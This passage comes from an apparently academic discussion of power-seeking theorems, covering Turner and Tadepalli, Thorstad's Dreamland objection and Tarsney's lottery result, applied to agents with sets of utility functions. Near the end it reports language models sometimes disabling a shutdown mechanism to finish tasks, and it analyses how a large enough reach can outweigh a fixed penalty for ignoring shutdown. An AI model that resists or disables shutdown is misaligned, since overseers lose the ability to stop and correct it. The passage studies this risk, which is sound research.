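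Turner and Tadepalli prove a general result for maximising, satisficing, quantilising from a uniform base distribution and several other procedures. If one set of outcomes contains n copies of another, at least n times as many reorderings of the utilities favour the larger set as favour the smaller.

They expect the tendency to strengthen as training improves, because an algorithm must be able to reach an outcome before a reward can steer it there. They illustrate this with *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game with many rooms and few rewards. The 2015 version of the DQN algorithm could not train an agent to leave the first room. By 2021, researchers had solved the game with the Go-Explore algorithm.

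Thorstad objects that such counts depend on how one divides up the outcomes. Suppose we replace the single state in which an agent is shut down with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. The agent can move freely within it but can never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorems imply that most reorderings favour entering it. One could then make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland, which is hard to believe. If instead a sensible agent would value all the Dreamland states alike, the number of states does not matter.

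The objection works against arguments based on counting outcomes, but the disc argument does not rely on counting them. Adding a thousand states that every utility function values equally would only add ties.

A result in Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) also avoids the problem. Tarsney compares the sets of lotteries that an agent can reach from two positions. If one set lies strictly inside the other, so that the larger set extends beyond it in every direction, any expected-utility maximiser that isn't indifferent between all outcomes strictly prefers the position with the larger set.

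Each of his agents has a single utility, but the result extends to a utility set if no mix of its members is constant. For any given lottery, some small shift of probability then improves it under every utility in U. An agent that applies maximality or E-admissibility to whole plans must therefore reject every plan that starts from the weaker position. In the disc, a manager who can choose between a reach of 1 and a reach of 10 must choose 10, though her rule still leaves the direction of change open.

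She may even have to take a risk to do so. Suppose that expanding has a 10% chance of producing a disaster worth −20 under both utilities. Expanding and then taking the compromise is worth 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 20 = 2.5 under each utility, while nothing within a reach of 1 is worth more than 1, so all three rules reject the cautious plans.

Tarsney warns against reading too much into such cases. Most real choices close off some outcomes while opening others, so neither position is more powerful in his sense. He expects the result to predict more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. When neither position is more powerful, the rule followed by an agent with a utility set is also likely to permit both choices.

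Avoiding shutdown is one way for an agent to keep outcomes reachable. Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave language models a series of tasks and warned them that starting the next one would trigger a shutdown. Models including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism to finish their work.

Designers might add a penalty for ignoring a shutdown instruction to every utility in U, but a large enough reach can outweigh any fixed penalty. Suppose the penalty is 20 and obeying is worth (0, 0). With a reach of 10, ignoring the instruction is worse than obeying under both utilities, so all three rules forbid it. With a reach of 30, all three rules permit either choice. With a reach of 100, ignoring the instruction and taking the compromise is worth (30, 30), so all three rules forbid obeying.

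Benavoli and colleagues propose giving the shutdown instruction strict priority over the agent's other tasks, so that no gain can compensate for ignoring it. This solves the problem at every k but violates continuity. A plan would then beat every other plan if its chance of ignoring the instruction were lower by even one in a billion, however badly it performed the task. To keep the agent useful, its designers would have to choose a threshold below which differences in probability count as zero.
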